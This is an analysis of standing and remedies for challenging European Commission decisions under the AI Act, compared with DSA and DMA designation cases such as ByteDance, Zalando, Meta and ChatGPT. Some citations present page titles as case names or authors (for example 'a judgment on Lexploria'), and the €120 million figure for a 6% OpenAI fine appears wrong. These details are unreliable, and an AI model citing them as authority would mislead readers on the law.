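Article 263 gives a company standing to challenge a Commission decision addressed to it. Member states, the European Parliament and the Council can also sue, without showing that the decision affects them. For example, the French government could challenge the designation of a French company's model.

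Everybody else normally has to show that the decision is of "direct and individual concern" to them. Direct concern means that the decision changes their legal position and leaves no discretion to those who implement it. Individual concern is harder to show. In the Court of Justice's *Plaumann & Co. v Commission of the European Economic Community* (1963), a Hamburg importer challenged the Commission's refusal to let West Germany reduce its customs duty on clementines. The Court held that a decision is of individual concern to outsiders only if it affects them because of attributes peculiar to them or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. Plaumann imported clementines, which anyone could start doing at any time, so its action failed.

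A rival would have trouble meeting either condition. If the Commission accepted the US company's arguments and removed its model from the stricter class, a rival with a similar model would face unequal competition, but its own duties would stay the same. It might do better to cite the decision when arguing that its own model should be removed too.

**Downstream firms** can suffer far more and still lack standing. If the Commission ordered the US company to withdraw its model and the Spanish firm's recruitment tool stopped working, the firm would be close to Plaumann's position, because any software company could buy access to a model as it does. It would have a better argument if the decision removed a right in its existing contract. In *Groupe Canal+* (2020), the Court of Justice annulled a decision that made a film studio's commitments binding, because the commitments interfered with a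 broadcaster's contractual rights.

A downstream modifier might also be able to challenge a model's designation. If the Spanish firm had used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the mixture-of-experts version, which took 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, it would be the provider of the modified model. On the Commission's reading, designating the original would then give the firm the heavier duties too. The firm could argue that it belonged to a small, closed group of companies that had made such changes before the decision, but the court might not accept that this sets it apart enough.

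Campaign groups usually fail to get their cases heard. In 1998 the Court of Justice refused to hear a case from Greenpeace because Greenpeace's members were affected in the same way as other local people. Environmental groups have since gained a special procedure for asking EU institutions to review acts that breach environmental law. They can challenge the reply in court, but there is no similar procedure for AI safety.

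Outsiders who cannot sue may still be able to intervene in someone else's case if they have an interest in its result. Memorex, the computer company whose complaint had helped start the case against IBM, intervened on the Commission's side. The Spanish firm could intervene to support the US company's challenge to a withdrawal order, but it could not keep the case going if the US company settled.

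### Rules that apply to everyone

Since the Lisbon Treaty, "regulatory acts" have been an exception to the usual test of standing, as Kucko (2017) explains in *Status of Natural or Legal Persons*. A person challenging such an act must show direct concern but not individual concern, provided that the act needs no implementing measures. Limante writes that this spares people from having to break the law to get into court.

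Inuit organisations and others challenged an EU law restricting trade in seal products. In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013), the Court of Justice held that regulatory acts are acts of general application other than legislation. The seal law was legislation, so the challengers could not rely on the exception for regulatory acts.

The AI Act and the Omnibus are also legislation, but a delegated act changing the 10^25 FLOP threshold would be a regulatory act. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 3 × 10^24, the US company's mixture-of-experts version would exceed it, and the company would have to notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties without any further decision. It should therefore be able to sue without showing that the change singled it out. The Commission could object that its answer to the company's arguments under Article 52 would be an implementing measure,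 but that objection seems weak because the duties would apply before the answer arrived.

A safety group that objected to a higher threshold would not benefit from the exception, because the change would not alter the group's own legal position. The rules may be loosening somewhat for those an act does affect. Burelli (2026) describes the Court of Justice's recent criteria for standing, for example in *Nicoventures*, as more flexible.

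### Whether a complaint gives a right to sue

Competition law gives complainants a way around *Plaumann*. In *Metro* (1977), the Court of Justice allowed the wholesaler Metro to challenge a Commission decision in favour of an electronics manufacturer. Metro had used its right under a regulation to complain to the Commission, and the Court considered that someone with that right should be able to go to court if the complaint fails. State aid law has a narrower exception that lets interested parties sue to protect their procedural rights, as a judgment on Lexploria shows.

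Whether a complainant can challenge the Commission's response in court depends on the stage of the procedure. In *Automec* (1990), also on Lexploria, a car dealer challenged a discouraging letter about its competition complaint. The court held the action inadmissible because the letter was only preparatory. In a second *Automec* judgment in 1992, the court reviewed a final rejection, but held that the Commission may set priorities and need not investigate every complaint, as long as it examines each one carefully and gives reasons.

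A downstream provider can invoke *Metro* because Article 89(2) of the AI Act gives it a legal right to complain. Its position is strongest if its complaint led the Commission to open a case that could end in a fine, since it then has the right to comment before the case closes. Uuk regards that right as consistent with competition practice. If the Commission opened such a case on the Spanish firm's complaint about missing documentation and closed it without asking for the firm's views, the firm could argue that this breached an essential procedural requirement. If the firm won, the Commission would have to let it comment and then make a new decision, but might still not fine the US company.

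If the complaint never led to a case, the firm's argument is much weaker. The AI Act, unlike competition law, does not require a formal decision to reject a complaint. The Commission would probably rely on *max.mobil* (2005), in which the Court of Justice held that a mobile phone operator that had complained about an Austrian measure could not challenge the Commission's refusal to use a discretionary power against Austria. The Spanish firm could reply that Article 89(2) gives it an express right to complain, which the operator lacked, but that right does not obviously include a right to a reasoned answer. People who cannot complain under Article 89 have no procedural right to rely on.

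### When the Commission does nothing

Article 265 of the Treaty allows an action against an institution for failure to act. The applicant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution has not defined its position within two months, the applicant has another two months to sue, plus the ten-day extension for distance.

This could help a provider whose arguments the Commission ignores, since Article 52 sets no deadline for a reply. If the Commission had still not answered the US company by 1 September 2027 and received a formal demand that day, it would have until 1 November to respond. If it did not, the company would have until 11 January 2028 to sue. A letter promising to keep studying the matter would probably not count as a position, but a refusal would, and the company would have to challenge it under Article 263 instead.

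Such actions can succeed. In *End the Cage Age v Commission* (2026), the organisers of a citizens' initiative with about 1.4 million supporters had asked for a ban on cages in farming. The Commission promised a proposal by the end of 2023, missed that date and did not set a new one. On 25 November 2026, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty to publish an updated timeline. The Commission must now comply with the judgment, which concerns the timeline and not the ban itself.

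The missing list of systemic-risk models looks like a similar failure, but Article 52(6) sets no deadline for publishing it, and standing is again a problem. Individuals can use Article 265 only for acts that the institution should have addressed to them, or that would concern them directly and individually. The organisers of the farming initiative had a recognised role in the procedure they had started, but a software firm that only wants to consult the list has no such role. The European Parliament or a member state could bring the case without this difficulty.

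### Attacking a rule indirectly

A company that misses the deadline for challenging a general rule can still challenge it when the Commission applies it. Article 277 of the Treaty lets any party to a case argue that a general rule is unlawful and that the court should not apply it. The US company could, for example, challenge its rejection and argue in the same case that the 10^25 threshold is disproportionate. It would probably lose on that point, since courts give lawmakers wide discretion on technical and political choices. If it won, the court would disregard the rule in that case, but the rule would remain in force.

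National courts provide another indirect way to challenge EU rules. The Court of Justice held in *Foto-Frost* (1987) that they cannot declare an EU act invalid, a ruling that *Meaning of regulatory act explained* cites as a reason why direct actions matter so much. Under Article 267, they can ask the Court of Justice to rule on an act's validity, and they must do so if they think the act may be invalid. If a Spanish consumer body sued the US company for skipping the tests that Article 55 requires, the company could argue that the rule behind its classification was invalid, and the Spanish court could refer the question.

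National courts can also ask the Court of Justice to review the validity of acts that nobody can challenge directly. In 2021, the Court ruled that a French banking federation could not have brought an annulment action against a European regulator's guidelines, but it still reviewed the guidelines' validity because a French court had asked it to. The Court should also be able to review the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models in this way.

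But under *TWD* (1994), a party that could undoubtedly have sued under Article 263 and missed the deadline may not contest the decision later through a national court. If the US company did not sue by 11 August 2027, it could no longer contest the Commission's rejection. The rule would not bar the Spanish firm, because its standing to sue under Article 263 was doubtful.

### Appeals and how long they take

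The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice within two months and ten days, but only on points of law. It could argue, for example, that the General Court had misread Article 51, but not that it should have relied on a different benchmark. An appeal does not normally suspend the judgment. If the appeal succeeds, the Court of Justice either decides the case itself or sends it back to the General Court.

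Such a case can take longer than a model stays on the market. WhatsApp sued in 2021, and the General Court dismissed the action as inadmissible in December 2022. The Court of Justice reversed that ruling in February 2026, more than four years after WhatsApp sued, but this established only that WhatsApp could bring the case. On the same timetable, the US company's case would return to the General Court in late 2031. The company might still want a ruling then, because it would affect later models and any fine for past breaches, but it should not expect one soon enough to help its current model commercially.

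### Whether the Commission may order interim measures

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, on urgent interim measures, is likely to be challenged in court if the Commission ever uses it. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) argued that the AI Act gives the Commission no such power over models. BSA (2026), a software industry association, also warned that the regulation should stay within the scope lawmakers agreed, though its statement was about access to models.

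The European Commission based the regulation on Article 92(6) of the AI Act, on evaluations, and Article 101(6), on "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fine proceedings. It is unclear whether either article is broad enough to cover an order that keeps a product off the market.

The wording supports the industry's argument. An order for interim measures is not an arrangement for an evaluation, and it is hardly a safeguard for the provider. It also comes before the fine proceedings covered by Article 101(6). In a 2014 case between the Parliament and the Commission, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it. When lawmakers wanted the Commission to have interim powers over online platforms, they wrote them into the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The regulation's recitals do not explain why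 interim measures are necessary.

The best precedent for the Commission is *Camera Care* (1980). The competition regulation then in force did not mention interim measures, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them because its power to end infringements might otherwise come too late to be effective. The Commission could make the same argument about its power to restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93. Uuk similarly describes Article 5(3) as a clarification that fits the EU's precautionary principle. But *Camera Care* concerned a power implied by the regulation itself. If the AI Act does not imply the same power, an implementing act cannot add it. The Court also required such measures to be temporary, but Article 5(3) sets no time limit.

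A provider would probably have to wait for an order before a court could rule on whether Article 5(3) is lawful. The deadline for challenging the regulation directly passed in October 2026, and a company would have had difficulty showing standing anyway, because Article 5(3) affects nobody until the Commission adopts a decision under it. If the US company received such an order on 3 April 2028, it would have until 13 June to sue. It could also ask the court's president to suspend the order, and argue under Article 277 that Article 5(3) is unlawful.

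## Designation of ChatGPT and court rulings on comparable decisions

An AI company can also fall into a stricter class under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. This class depends on how many people use a service, regardless of which model it runs on. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot in the class.

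No court has reviewed that decision, but the EU courts have ruled on several other designations under the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts extra duties on the largest digital companies, called gatekeepers. Some of the wording in the AI Act's procedure for contesting a classification comes from the DMA, so these rulings are the closest guide to how judges would treat such a dispute.

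### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

The DSA threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI reported about 159.1 million such users for ChatGPT's search function over the six months to March 2026, about 3.5 times the threshold.

It was harder to decide what kind of service ChatGPT is. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, but ChatGPT writes an answer instead of returning a list of links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the Commission should still treat it as a search engine, based on what it does for its users. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) preferred to classify it as a mixture of search engine and platform. The European Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" but designated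 it only as a search engine, because it can search the web to answer a prompt.

Stan (2026) suggests in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that OpenAI might have welcomed the platform label, because platforms have some protection from liability for what their users post. The label alone would probably not have helped OpenAI much, since the DSA's hosting protection covers information that a service stores for its users, and ChatGPT generates its answers itself.

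### What the designation covers

OpenAI's figure counts only people who use the search function. Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search, and it is unsettled how far the stricter duties apply to them. According to Stan, for example, the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for.

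*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways to bring more of the chatbot under the DSA. OpenAI must assess risks from the service and its "related systems", and the chat function may be one of those. Even if it isn't, the model's training and design affect which sources the search function selects and how it presents them, so OpenAI would have to examine the model to some extent. The second argument seems safer because it does not require the Commission to treat a conversation as a search, but it would not cover harm from conversations unrelated to search.

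The US company in the running example could face the same question. Suppose 60 million people in the EU use its chatbot each month, and the company estimates that 35 million of them use web search. It would be below the threshold if it could prove the lower figure, but above it if the Commission could count all 60 million users.

### What OpenAI has to do, and from when

OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of the service every year, including risks to elections, minors and users' mental well-being, and take measures to reduce them. It must also:

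- pay for an independent audit at least once a year
- give approved researchers access to data
- offer a version of its recommendations that does not rely on profiling
- keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows
- pay the Commission a yearly supervisory fee

The advertising archive matters because OpenAI announced a few weeks before the designation that it would let advertisers place ads in ChatGPT across Europe. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for model providers. For OpenAI, a 6% fine would be €120 million.

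Reports disagree about when these duties start. Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) and Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) give the end of November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". January is right, since four months from 31 August runs past November. The error may have started with the Commission, because MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), which summarised the official statement that morning, also gave November.

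The AliExpress and Temu cases suggest that the Commission takes the risk assessment seriously. Creatives Unite reports that the Commission fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million in July, both for failing to assess risks properly.

OpenAI does not appear to have challenged the designation. Its deadline probably passed in mid-November, two months and ten days after notification, although a case filed near the deadline might not be public yet. Another AI company, X.AI Holdings, has a DSA case pending, but the suit it filed in February concerns a fine, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026).

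### Three thresholds compared

The three laws all use numbers to decide who belongs in the stricter class, but passing the threshold has different effects:

| | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 45 million monthly users in the EU | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, plus €7.5 billion in EU turnover or €75 billion in market value | 10^25 FLOP of training compute |
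| Effect of passing it | The Commission designates the service | The company can try to rebut a presumption | The provider can try to rebut a presumption |
| Start of the duties | Four months after notification of the designation | Within six months of the designation | When the model meets the condition |
| Can the figure fall later? | Yes | Yes | No |

A company that passes the DSA threshold can contest its designation only by disputing the user count, the type of service or the law itself, not by showing that its service is harmless. DMA cases are therefore better precedents for rebutting the AI Act's presumption.

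### How hard it is to rebut a presumption

The Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a gatekeeper on 5 September 2023. ByteDance's EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, but its market value was above €75 billion and TikTok had enough users to qualify. The company sued in November 2023 and obtained a fast-track procedure. The General Court dismissed the action on 17 July 2024 (Pingen, 2024, in *DMA*).

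ByteDance argued that most of its value came from its business in Asia and that its low EU turnover showed a limited presence in Europe. The Commission had dismissed this as irrelevant. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, the court held that the Commission was wrong to rule out the turnover evidence, because a company can in principle use it to rebut the presumption. ByteDance still lost because it had not shown that anything prevented it from using its worldwide wealth to strengthen TikTok in Europe.

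The company also argued that TikTok did not lock people in, because most of its users also used rival networks. At the appeal hearing in May 2026, its lawyer put the share at 70% to 80% (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). The General Court had considered this unsurprising, because many people already had Facebook or Instagram accounts when TikTok arrived and using several networks is common.

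The court required arguments that call the presumption into question "with a high degree of plausibility". It based this standard on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the DMA. ByteDance has appealed, arguing that raising doubts should be enough, and that the Commission would then have to investigate them.

On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice on the case, proposed dismissing the appeal. The opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the judges (Schrepel, 2026, *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*). Biondi kept the high standard and wrote that the arguments must be "genuinely compelling", but called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" unfortunate. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled yet.

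Article 52(2) of the AI Act contains "exceptionally" but not "manifestly", which the Commission added in its guidelines. If the Court of Justice decided that the General Court's high standard depends mainly on "manifestly", OpenAI could argue that the AI Act sets a lower one. If the Court of Justice upheld the General Court's reasoning in full, the Commission could point to "exceptionally" and defend its guidelines more easily. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance judgment, so the standard has little precedent.

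The DMA, unlike the AI Act, also lets the Commission open a market investigation before deciding, provided the company's arguments are strong enough. Biondi thinks the Commission must investigate such arguments unless it accepts them outright. Wolters Kluwer points out that every service investigated this way escaped designation, including Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing. The Commission also accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser without an investigation. Companies have therefore rebutted the presumption several times by persuading the Commission rather than the court.

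Article 52 of the AI Act only lets the Commission accept or reject a provider's arguments. OpenAI could therefore argue for a more generous standard, because it would have no later investigation to complete its evidence. The Commission would probably answer that it accepts new information after the notice, and that OpenAI therefore doesn't need a later investigation.

### How much room the Commission has

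The ByteDance judgment also shows that a court can uphold a decision despite mistakes. The Commission gave ByteDance a preliminary response to its arguments but did not mention its view that the company had an "ecosystem", a group of connected services that reinforce each other. The court accepted that ByteDance had not heard about this beforehand, but it upheld the decision because the other reasons were sufficient.

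A model provider should therefore challenge every reason that could by itself support the classification. If the Commission rejected the US company's arguments because of both its benchmark results and its new training techniques, proving an error about the techniques might not change the outcome, since the benchmark results could be enough to support the decision.

*Zalando* (2025) concerned how to count a platform's users. The German fashion retailer sells its own goods and those of other merchants on the same website, and only the sales by other merchants make it a platform under the DSA. More than 83 million people used the site each month. Zalando used the other merchants' share of the value of its sales to estimate that only about 30 million of them counted.

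The General Court sided with the Commission on 3 September 2025. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other merchants' offers, so the Commission could count all 83 million. The court also rejected the complaint that the DSA's counting rules were too vague. Zalando announced an appeal.

The ruling would hurt the US company in the chatbot example. If the company estimated its 35 million search users from the share of prompts that trigger a search, the Commission could reply that the company had no record of who used the function and count all 60 million. The same reasoning could apply to training compute. A provider may leave failed experiments out of its total, but if its logs don't separate them from the runs that improved the model, the Commission would have a good argument for counting everything. Keeping separate records from the start would cost the provider much less than losing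 that argument.

The General Court also gave the Commission room to decide what counts as one service. Apple runs five app stores, for phones, tablets, watches, computers and televisions, and claimed that only the phone store passed the thresholds. On 8 July 2026, the General Court (2026) held that the Commission could treat all five as one service because developers and users use them for the same purpose. By analogy, a provider would struggle to avoid classification by giving each version of a model a different name. But the analogy is loose, because the court relied on the DMA's definition of an app store, and the AI Act has no comparable definition of a single model.

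### Attacking the law instead of the decision

Amazon challenged the DSA's 45-million-user rule itself, not its own user count. It argued that the rule was unlawful because online shops do not create the same risks to society as social networks, and because the resulting duties interfered with its fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business.

The General Court dismissed that action on 19 November 2025. It accepted that the duties were costly and restricted Amazon's freedom, but found the restriction justified. The court reasoned that lawmakers have wide discretion and could reasonably conclude that very large marketplaces create systemic risks, for example by spreading illegal products. Amazon announced an appeal.

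This makes it unlikely that the US company could overturn the 10^25 threshold just by showing that some models above it are harmless. The AI Act's lawmakers also have a defence that the DSA's lacked, because a provider can try to rebut the presumption for its own model.

Apple also challenged the rule requiring it to make its iOS operating system work with other companies' products, a duty that followed from its designation. The General Court refused to consider the argument. Under Article 277 of the Treaty, a company can challenge a general rule only if the decision before the court is based on that rule or has a direct legal connection with it. Apple's designation was based on the DMA article that defines gatekeepers, and the duty came from a different article.

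The AI Act has much the same structure, with classification in Articles 51 and 52 and the stricter duties in Article 55. In a case about its classification, the US company could therefore challenge the threshold but probably not the duty to evaluate its model. To challenge that duty, it would have to wait until the Commission ordered a measure or imposed a fine.

The company would have one argument that Apple lacked. The court relied partly on a gatekeeper's ability to ask the Commission to examine its compliance measures, which may lead to a binding decision that the gatekeeper can challenge without first breaking the law. The AI Act gives model providers no such procedure. But the court also mentioned other decisions that could allow a challenge, so the argument might still fail.

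Apple's claims over iMessage failed for a different reason. The Commission had decided not to designate iMessage but still classified it as a type of service that the DMA covers. The court held that Apple could not challenge those decisions. Similarly, if the Commission accepted the US company's arguments but wrote that its model was close to the most advanced ones, the company probably could not challenge that remark.

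### When procedure defeats the Commission

The Commission designated Meta as a gatekeeper for several services, and Meta contested the designation for two of them, Messenger and the classified-ads service Marketplace. On 3 June 2026, the General Court upheld the designation for Messenger and annulled it for Marketplace, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper* (2026).

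PwC's *General Court annuls decision designating Meta as gatekeeper as regards Marketplace* gives two reasons for the annulment. The Commission had relied on data from the previous three years and ignored changes that Meta made at the end of July 2023, about five weeks before the designation. It also had not properly explained its classification of Marketplace, so neither Meta nor the court could check its reasoning. The European Audiovisual Observatory adds that the changes had made the Commission's method for identifying business users inadequate.

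The Commission could make a similar mistake with an AI model. The US company sends forecasts with its notice in March 2027 and test results for the finished model in May. If the Commission rejected the company's arguments on 1 June without addressing the May results, the company could cite the Marketplace ruling. The Commission might reply that, under its guidelines, it compares models at the time of notification. That reply would be weak if the May results showed that the forecasts were wrong.

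Meta gained little in practice from the judgment. Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation* (2026) reports that Marketplace had already left the Commission's list in April 2025, 14 months before the judgment, because it no longer had enough business users.

The Commission also lost two cases about the form of its decisions. Very large platforms pay a supervisory fee that depends partly on their number of users. The Commission set out its method for counting users in the same implementing decisions that fixed the fees for 2023. Meta and TikTok challenged those decisions in cases T-55/24 and T-58/24.

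The General Court annulled the decisions on 10 September 2025. It held that the counting method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, which the Parliament and the Council can block. The court kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could adopt the method properly, and it did not find that Meta and TikTok owed nothing.

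The Commission could designate Zalando without a delegated act on counting users because the DSA makes such an act optional for designation, and companies publish their own figures. It could not charge a fee without one because the court held that the DSA required the counting method to be in a delegated act.

A similar dispute could arise under the AI Act, because the Commission's detailed rules for counting training compute are in non-binding guidelines. Suppose another company used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and 1.5 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. Its total would be 1.05 × 10^25, just above the threshold, only because the guidelines count the synthetic data. If the Commission treated that rule as binding, the company could argue, as in the fee cases, that the Commission had used the wrong kind of act.

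The company would probably lose on synthetic data, because recital 111 of the AI Act mentions generating it as part of the total training compute. It would have a better chance against a counting rule that appears only in the guidelines, though the Commission could still try to justify the result from the wording of the Act. The fee cases help a provider only if the Act requires the Commission to put the rule in a particular kind of legal act.

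### Requests to suspend a designation

ByteDance asked the General Court to suspend its designation while the case was pending, and the court's president refused on 9 February 2024. The company feared that it would have to reveal confidential information about how TikTok profiles its users. The president found that ByteDance had not shown a real risk of disclosure or that disclosure would cause serious and irreparable harm.

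Amazon was partly successful at first. In September 2023, the president suspended its duty to publish an archive of its advertisements, but not its duty to offer recommendations without profiling. The Commission appealed, and in March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice cancelled the suspension. He accepted that Amazon had an arguable case and would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm from publishing the archive. But he gave more weight to the public interest in applying the DSA, because a suspension could delay achieving its aims for years.

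A model provider that wants to avoid the stricter duties during a court case could therefore prove irreparable harm, for example from a leak of its model's weights, and still lose because the law exists to prevent large-scale harm to the public. It should have a better chance with a narrow request, such as an order that the Commission's experts examine the weights only on the company's own servers.

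### Why compute is different from a count of users

User numbers measure a service's reach, which is a direct concern of the DSA and the DMA. A service with 159 million users can spread illegal content widely, and a gatekeeper matters to businesses because their customers use it. Training compute, by contrast, is only an indirect sign of what a model can do.

A model provider can therefore offer a kind of evidence that ByteDance could not. The AI Act presumes that a model matches the capabilities of the most advanced models, and benchmarks can test that fairly directly. ByteDance had to argue about how far users and businesses depended on TikTok, which is harder to measure. A court should expect strong evidence from a model provider too, but if a broad set of tests puts the model far behind the most advanced models, that evidence would be harder to dismiss than ByteDance's.

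Exceeding the threshold by a wide margin also means less for compute than for user numbers. In ByteDance's case, TikTok's large number of users supported the presumption. ChatGPT's search function has about 3.5 times as many users as the DSA threshold and is clearly a large service. The US company's model is at 3.6 times the AI Act's compute threshold but could still be well behind the best models of 2027, because developers use more compute each year.

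A service can lose its designation when its user numbers fall. Marketplace left the Commission's list when it lost business users, and the Commission can end a DSA designation if a service stays below 45 million users for a year. A model's training compute never decreases, so a provider whose model becomes outdated cannot leave the stricter class in this way.

Compute is harder for outsiders to check as well. Online platforms must publish their user numbers every six months, so journalists and competitors can see when a service nears the user threshold. A model provider sends its compute estimate to the Commission, and the estimate may be off by up to 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the compute threshold. In such a close case, a court would have to decide whether to trust the provider's method before considering the presumption, and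 *ByteDance* and *Zalando* offer little guidance on that.
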